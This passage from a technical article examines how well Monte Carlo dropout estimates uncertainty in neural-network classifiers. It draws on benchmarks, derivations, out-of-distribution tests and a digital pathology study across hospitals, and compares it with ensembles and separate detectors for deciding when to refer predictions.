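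Despite the improvement, the rule usually scored lower than accepting every prediction would. Accepting every prediction gives an uncertainty accuracy equal to the ordinary accuracy, because all the right predictions count and none of the wrong ones do. Before tuning, uncertainty accuracy was below ordinary accuracy in six of the seven combinations of data and features. In those six, the rule set aside more right predictions than wrong ones. After tuning, uncertainty accuracy was still lower in 16 of 21 results and higher in two.

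The entropy can still be a useful signal, because uncertainty accuracy treats setting aside a right prediction as just as bad as accepting a wrong one, which corresponds to a ratio of c = 2 in the previous section. In the constructed set, a threshold of 0.10 catches 7 of the 10 errors, but its uncertainty accuracy is 88%, compared with 90% for accepting everything. A hospital that considers an accepted error ten times as bad as a referral would still prefer that threshold to accepting everything.

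Some of the differences are also tiny. On the breast tumours, ordinary accuracy rose from 98.25% to 99.12%, which is consistent with an increase from 112 to 113 correct predictions out of 114. Asgharnezhad and colleagues did not include the score for a single run, so their results show that tuning improves Monte Carlo dropout, but not that tuned dropout is better than a single run.

### A benchmark of many methods

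The broadest recent comparison is the benchmark that Hofman and colleagues published with their package *probly* in 2026. It covers 23 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with three training runs for each method. The dropout networks made 100 passes at a dropout rate of 50%. For dropout and the other sampling methods, the benchmark ranks predictions by the entropy of the mean prediction, so it tests whether repeated passes are useful but not whether their spread is.

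Hofman and colleagues summarise each method by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of rejected inputs. Subtracting that area from 1 gives the error rate on accepted inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage, as in the table.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten separately trained networks | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Gaussian weights | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Single network | 7.3% | 0.7% |
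| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| Laplace approximation | 8.4% | 0.7% |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 8.6% | 0.6% |

Monte Carlo dropout did worse than a single ordinary network on both datasets, and the difference was larger than the variation between training runs. On ImageNet, the gap was much smaller than the one Geifman and El-Yaniv found. This fits the idea that the spread of the predicted class's probability was the wrong score for 1,000 classes, since entropy stays high when that probability is low. But the two studies used different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

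The average accepted error depends on how accurate a network is as well as on how well it ranks its predictions. If a share a of all predictions is right and the ranking is random, the average accuracy among accepted predictions is a. With a perfect ranking, every accepted prediction is right as long as coverage c is at most a, and above that the accuracy is a/c. Averaging over all levels of coverage gives

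a + ∫ₐ¹ (a/c) dc = a − a ln a

For a network that is right 80% of the time, the average accepted error is therefore 20% with a random ranking and 2.1% with a perfect one. At 79% accuracy, the figures are 21% and 2.4%. Training a network with half the units missing in the affected layers can easily reduce its accuracy, and a drop of half a point to three points might alone explain the gap of 0.6 points on ImageNet. The result is therefore stronger evidence against Monte Carlo dropout as a complete method than against its ranking of predictions.

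The ranking can also change for reasons unrelated to model uncertainty. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, does not alter any predicted class, yet the average accepted error on ImageNet was 1.3 points higher with it than without it. If both results come from the same trained networks, the whole difference is due to the ranking. Temperature scaling cannot change the ranking when there are only two classes, but with more classes it changes how much the unlikely ones contribute to the entropy, and so can reorder the inputs. A difference of half a point between two methods may therefore reflect the scale of their logits rather than how much information their predictions contain about their errors.

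Gaussian weights beat the single network on ImageNet but were the worst of these methods on CIFAR-10, possibly because of how they were initialized. On ImageNet, the Gaussians started out very narrow and centred on pretrained weights, so the network probably stayed close to one that already worked well. On CIFAR-10, they were not initially centred on pretrained weights.

The ensemble was the best method in the table on both datasets. Its members differ because of randomness in training and, on CIFAR-10, different starting weights, whereas dropout passes all share one set of trained weights. Part of the ensemble's lead probably comes from better predictions, as averaging separately trained networks usually improves accuracy. Training the ensemble-based methods on ImageNet took about 25 hours, compared with about 3 for a single network. At prediction time, however, the ensemble needs only 10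 runs per image, compared with 100 for the dropout network.

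## When the spread is low and the prediction is wrong

If a mistake in a dropout network's trained weights doesn't depend on a few particular units, every pass repeats it. The spread is then small, so the user accepts the wrong prediction. A calculation for a single layer shows what affects the spread and explains much of what goes wrong in larger networks.

### What determines the size of the spread

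The last layer of a two-class network receives n numbers, x_1 to x_n, from the layer before and multiplies each by a weight. Dropout keeps each number with probability q (written r in the weight-decay formula earlier) and otherwise replaces it with zero. Dividing by q makes up for the missing numbers, so the logit in one pass is

z = (m_1 w_1 x_1 + … + m_n w_n x_n) / q

where m_i is 1 if number i stays and 0 if it drops out. On average z equals w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n, the logit with dropout switched off. Each m_i has a variance of q(1 − q), so m_i / q has a variance of q(1 − q)/q² = (1 − q)/q. Because the m_i are independent, the variances of the terms add up:

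Var(z) = ((1 − q)/q) × (w_1² x_1² + … + w_n² x_n²)

*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) derives the variance in the same way. The variance does not depend directly on the number of training examples, which can affect the spread only by changing the fitted weights. It does depend directly on the dropout rate, but *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out that this rate is a training choice and does not itself measure uncertainty.

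In a constructed case, 100 inputs to the layer each contribute 0.04 to a logit of 4. The squared contributions sum to 100 × 0.0016 = 0.16, so the logit spread is 0.40 at q = 0.5. Raising q to 0.9 reduces the factor (1 − q)/q from 1 to 1/9 and the logit spread to 0.13, but doesn't change how likely the prediction is to be wrong.

The spread also depends on how many units contribute to the logit. If one input contributed the whole logit of 4, the logit spread at q = 0.5 would be 4, and if 10,000 inputs contributed 0.0004 each, it would be 0.04. The spread under dropout therefore measures how far a prediction relies on a few units, not whether it is correct. Suppose a network has learned to recognise a disease by a mark that one hospital prints on its scans. If hundreds of units respond to the mark, removing half of them hardly changes the logit, so the passes give similar predictions even though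 these are based on the mark rather than anything about the patient.

A threshold works only at the dropout rate for which the developer tuned it. Suppose 50 of the 100 inputs contribute 0.04 each and the other 50 contribute −0.04 each. The logit is 0 and the mean prediction is about 0.5, but the squared contributions still sum to 0.16. The probability spread is about 0.10 at q = 0.5 and 0.03 at q = 0.9. With θ = 0.05, the user sets this near-even prediction aside at q = 0.5 but accepts it at q = 0.9.

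This calculation keeps the weights fixed, as when someone changes the dropout rate only at prediction time. Retraining at a new rate also changes the weights, which can partly offset the effect of the new rate. Gal and Ghahramani trained tanh networks on the carbon dioxide measurements with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The uncertainty differed at first but was almost the same by the end of training. That was a small regression problem with two similar rates, so it is weak evidence that a threshold can be reused after retraining at a new rate. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, reports that lower dropout rates do reduce the uncertainty in a network of a given size.

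*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that the mutual information from dropout passes fell within a fairly narrow range. It suggests that such scores may be good enough for ranking inputs but are less suitable where their absolute values matter. Ranking is enough to select inputs for a target coverage, but applying a fixed θ from another network depends on the absolute values.

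### More data, same spread

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the dropout spread need not shrink as data accumulate, as a posterior should. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) expands and corrects his analysis of a single linear layer. In the simplest version, K weights with constant inputs of 1 learn to predict one quantity from repeated measurements with average ȳ. Minimising the squared error averaged over masks gives

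variance over passes = K q(1 − q) ȳ² / (1 + q(K − 1))²

which contains neither the number of measurements nor how much they vary. With K = 100 and q = 0.5, the spread is about a tenth of ȳ. For a room at 20 °C it is 2 degrees, whether the layer has learned from ten readings or ten million. If each reading has an error of 1 degree, the standard error of the average is 0.3 degrees after ten readings and 0.001 after a million.

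The spread even depends on the choice of scale. The same room is at 68 °F, which gives a spread of 6.7 °F, or 3.7 °C. At 0 °C, the spread after one reading would be zero. Real networks are less extreme because they usually have constant terms that dropout does not change, but the example shows that the spread can have little to do with the amount of evidence.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for any architecture. Copying every training example leaves the average loss unchanged for every setting of the weights, so training has the same optimum and the spread stays the same. A Bayesian model that counted the copies as new observations would become more certain. They concede that the case is "somewhat contrived". Their proof also keeps the weight decay fixed, whereas the Bayesian formula for λ halves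 it when the number of examples doubles. The weaker penalty usually allows larger weights, which would widen the spread if anything.

The better reply is that the dropout rate can be learned along with the weights. *Deep Insights* proves for linear regression that the best rate under the variational objective falls to zero as the data grow without limit, so all passes eventually agree. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) turned this into a practical method. Its objective is the average loss plus a term that pulls the dropout rate towards 0.5, with a strength proportional to the number of units divided by the number of examples. This term dominates when there are few examples, but with many the loss outweighs it and favours less dropout. Ordinary training can't adjust the rate through masks of zeros and ones, because these don't change smoothly with it, so the method uses masks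 with values between 0 and 1, mostly close to 0 or 1.

They tested the method on points scattered around a straight line. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 points, and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The model uncertainty also fell. By the single-layer formula, however, this change in rate would only reduce the spread to between 0.5 and 0.8 of its original value, while the standard error of a fitted line would shrink about 32-fold. Any further reduction in the spread has to come from the weights. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation, but note that it gives no guarantee of how close the result is to exact inference.

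Learning the dropout rate can also produce a poor one. In one regression setting in *Deep Insights*, a rate of 0.5 was better according to the training objective, although a network without dropout gave the test data a higher likelihood. This conflict disappeared with 50 million training points. Learning the rate also doesn't help someone using a network whose developer fixed it by hand, as Leibig and colleagues did.

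### Far from the training data

Once an input to a ReLU network is far enough from the origin, moving it twice as far out roughly doubles the values that reach the last layer. In the constructed case with q = 0.5, this raises the logit from 4 to 8 and the logit spread from 0.40 to 0.80. But the sigmoid compresses differences much more at 8 than at 4, so the probability spread falls from about 0.007 to 0.0003, and the less familiar input looks more certain.

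Gal and Ghahramani's sketch of a distant point shows the opposite, with functions that range over both classes. This requires the logit spread to be large compared with the mean logit, and the ratio of the two stays the same as the point moves outwards. Far out, passes with positive logits give probabilities near 1, and passes with negative logits give probabilities near 0. If a is the share of passes with positive logits, the spread of the probabilities approaches √(a(1 − a)). The table gives this limit for logits with a bell-shaped distribution.

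| Mean logit divided by logit spread | Share of passes that favour the other class | Probability spread far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| 10 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The evenly balanced input belongs in the top row. Its probability spread rises from 0.10 to 0.17 when the input doubles, and to 0.40 when it grows tenfold. The input with a logit of 4 belongs in the bottom row. With θ = 0.10, a user would eventually accept any input with a ratio above about 2.3 as it is scaled up, no matter how far. Gal and Ghahramani observed widening uncertainty in regression, but this doesn't show that the probability spread will widen here, because a regression network has no sigmoid to compress it.

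A second failure occurs when a feature never appears in training, so its input to a linear model is zero in every training example. In the linear regression that *Deep Insights* analyses, the exact posterior leaves that input's weight as uncertain as under the prior, with a standard deviation of 1. The best dropout solution sets the weight to 0, because the prior penalises any other value and the weight has no effect on the fit to the training data. A new example that contains only this feature therefore gets the same output in every pass. In a classifier without a constant term, that output would be a probability of 0.5 with a spread of 0, the same as for the coin toss, although here the cause is a lack of data.

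A similar problem occurs in the gaps between groups of training examples. Along a straight line through the input space, the output of a ReLU unit in the first hidden layer is zero up to some point and then rises steadily, or the reverse. The square of this output is convex, and so is any sum of such squares. If dropout acts only on these units and the logit comes next, the logit variance is such a sum, so between two points it can't exceed the larger of its values at those points. For example, if the logit spread is 0.4 at two groups of examples, it can't be larger in the gap between them, even if the gap contains no data, whereas an exact posterior can widen there. The probability spread may still rise if the logit passes through 0. The proof doesn't cover networks with more hidden layers.

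### Tests on unfamiliar images

Leibig and colleagues ran their two retina networks on 49,101 ImageNet photographs, none of which contained a retina. On average, predictions for these photographs had larger spreads than predictions for the Kaggle retinal images, especially in the network for moderate disease. But the distributions overlapped, so no threshold could separate the two sets of images. Leibig and colleagues attribute the overlap to the many borderline retinas, which also have large spreads.

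The results for the Messidor images suggest that the spread is related more to how difficult an image is than to how closely it resembles the training data. The Messidor images had a lower average spread than the Kaggle test images, although only the Kaggle images came from the same source as the training data. The networks were also more accurate on Messidor, so the lower spread was appropriate. But a user can't take a low spread as a sign that an input resembles the training data.

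Smith and Gal looked for failures more systematically. They trained a second network to compress each handwritten digit to two numbers and to draw an image from any such pair, which gave them a two-dimensional map of images. They then measured the mutual information of a dropout classifier at each point. The results were sensible close to the training digits, but farther away the map had "holes", regions where the classifier made confident predictions for images that were essentially nonsense, such as a shapeless scrawl it classified as a 2.

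The holes lay away from the data. Mutual information was also low between neighbouring classes, but rightly so, since the images there were ambiguous digits of a kind the network had seen. When Smith and Gal instead blended two digits pixel by pixel, which produces images unlike any real digit, the mutual information rose to a clear peak halfway through the blend. Disagreement between passes can thus detect some unfamiliar images and miss others. Smith and Gal attribute the holes to the approximation, which covers only the part of the posterior near one good setting of the weights. People can also deliberately craft inputs that make a wrong prediction look certain.

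### A new hospital and a rarer cancer

Changes of scanner, staining or patient group make inputs unfamiliar in subtler ways than unrelated photographs, which a person would notice at once. Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, studied the effect of such a change on networks that detect breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. They trained five 18-layer ResNets on slides from two Dutch centres and tested them on about 41,000 Dutch patches and 39,000 patches from a Swedish hospital.

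They compared three ways of obtaining several predictions: 50 dropout passes with half the units removed before the last layer, one run of each of the five networks, and 50 runs of a single network on randomly altered copies of the patch. The table gives the probability that a random wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. A patch is classified as cancer if its predicted probability of cancer exceeds 0.5.

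| Uncertainty score | Dutch patches | Swedish patches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, variance | 0.627 | 0.590 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, entropy of the mean | 0.626 | 0.588 |
| Five networks, variance | 0.824 | 0.768 |
| Five networks, entropy of the mean | 0.818 | 0.766 |
| Altered copies, variance | 0.812 | 0.764 |
| Altered copies, entropy of the mean | 0.807 | 0.761 |

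The classifier was about as accurate after the move, labelling 91.4% of patches correctly in the Dutch data and 91.8% in the Swedish data, but every uncertainty score became worse at identifying the errors. A referral rule based on these scores can therefore deteriorate while accuracy holds steady, and a hospital that monitors only accuracy would miss the change.

The average over 50 Monte Carlo dropout passes was a far worse guide than the ordinary score in both countries. The size of the gap is puzzling because dropout was applied only before the last layer, so the two scores should be close, as they were in macro F1 for Holm and colleagues' text classifiers. Something specific to this network or its implementation may be responsible, so the result is weaker evidence against dropout in general than it looks.

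The Swedish figures are also inconsistent. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues report another score, based on how far the mean prediction is from 0.5, and conclude that only this score stays better than the ordinary score after the change of hospital. It reached 0.791 for the five networks. But with two classes, this score and the entropy of the mean always rank predictions in the same order, so their results must be the same. The results match in the Dutch data but differ in the Swedish data. Until someone explains the difference, it is unclear whether the five networks still beat the ordinary score in Sweden.

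A rarer form of the disease caused more problems than the new hospital. About 70% of breast cancers are ductal and about 10% lobular, and lobular tumours are harder for pathologists to see. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues compared 3,480 Swedish patches of each type, adding the same 3,480 healthy patches to both sets. They did not include Monte Carlo dropout in this test. The error rate was 6.1% on the ductal set and 17.7% on the lobular set. With the mean of the five networks, the chance of ranking a wrong prediction as more uncertain than a right one was 0.842 on the ductal set and 0.678 on the lobular set. With the ordinary score, that chance fell by almost the same amount, from 0.829 to 0.663. Both scores were therefore worse at detecting errors on the set with more errors. A plausible reason is that a missed lobular tumour looks to the network like healthy tissue, which was common in its training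 data.

### Ensembles

The members of an ensemble can disagree on inputs where all the passes of one network repeat the same mistake. Smith and Gal pooled the passes of a small ensemble of dropout networks, which closed some of the holes in their map. They caution that pooling approximates the posterior well only if the posterior consists of many separate peaks of similar size and training reaches each about equally often.

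In the lymph node study, five networks improved on the ordinary score by 0.026 on Dutch patches and 0.015 on the lobular set, a small gain for training five networks instead of one. The spread of five predictions is also imprecise, with a relative error of about 35% by the bell-curve formula. Adding dropout passes to each network, as Smith and Gal did, gives more predictions but no more independent solutions.

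An ensemble's members can also agree because none of them has learned anything about a feature. If the feature never occurs in training, weight decay can shrink its weight to zero in every member. Osband and colleagues prevent this by giving each member a second network with fixed random weights and training the sum of the two to fit the data. Where there are data, the trainable network cancels the random one and the members agree. For the unseen feature, nothing cancels the random weights, so each member keeps its own and they disagree by as much as the prior allows. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, training each member this way on slightly different noisy labels is equivalent to drawing from the exact posterior. Osband and colleagues used the method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It looks promising for classifiers too, but their experiments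 don't test decisions to accept or refer a prediction.

### A separate detector

Another option is to use a separate program to detect unfamiliar images. Leibig and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Its input was the 512 numbers that the retina network computes just before its output, and it compressed them through a layer of 32 units. Because it was trained only on retinal images, its reconstruction error was clearly higher for ImageNet photographs. This error separated the two kinds of image much better than the spread had.

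The detector needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs. A developer could set its limit at the 99th percentile of the reconstruction errors on familiar validation images, which would refer about 1% of familiar cases unnecessarily. But the detector can't replace the spread, because unfamiliar inputs are not always misclassified. Messidor images had slightly higher reconstruction errors than Kaggle images, though the networks classified them more accurately. A sensible rule would accept a prediction only if both the spread and the reconstruction error are low.

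Such a detector will probably work less well on subtle changes, because it uses the numbers that the classifier computes and can't detect a difference that the classifier has already discarded. If a lobular tumour produces nearly the same 512 numbers as healthy tissue, the autoencoder will reconstruct them well, and the wrong prediction will pass both limits.

### Retuning the threshold on local data

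Retuning θ helps if a new scanner makes all spreads larger or smaller but doesn't change their order. The old threshold then refers too many or too few cases, and a sample of labelled local cases is enough to correct it. The same applies after a change in the dropout rate. Monitoring the share of referred cases can give an early warning without labels, but it isn't reliable. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues suspect that predictions varied about as much on the Swedish patches as on the Dutch ones, in which case coverage would hardly have changed.

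No threshold can repair a poor ranking. Suppose the uncertainties of right and wrong predictions follow two bell curves of equal width, and a hospital is willing to refer 20% of the right predictions. With the Swedish figure of 0.590 for the dropout variance, the threshold would catch about 30% of the errors. This would lower the error rate only from 8.2% to 7.2%. With the ordinary score's figure of 0.779, it would catch about 60% and lower the error rate to 4.3%. (The study's abstract says that uncertainty estimates detect 70% to 90% of errors, but this appears to mistake such ranking figures for detection rates.)

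Some confident errors in a local sample will turn out to be labeling mistakes. Leibig and colleagues point out that an easy image with a wrong label should produce a low spread and an apparently wrong prediction. A second reader should therefore check those cases before anyone tightens the threshold because of them.

The hospital can also use the local sample to check whether retuning the threshold is worthwhile. For each known subtype of the disease, it can calculate how often a wrong prediction has a larger spread than a right one. If this happens only slightly more than half the time for lobular tumours, a new threshold will not make the network safe for those patients. The labelled cases would then be more useful as training data, and until the network has been retrained on them, a pathologist has to read every slide on which a lobular tumour is a serious possibility.
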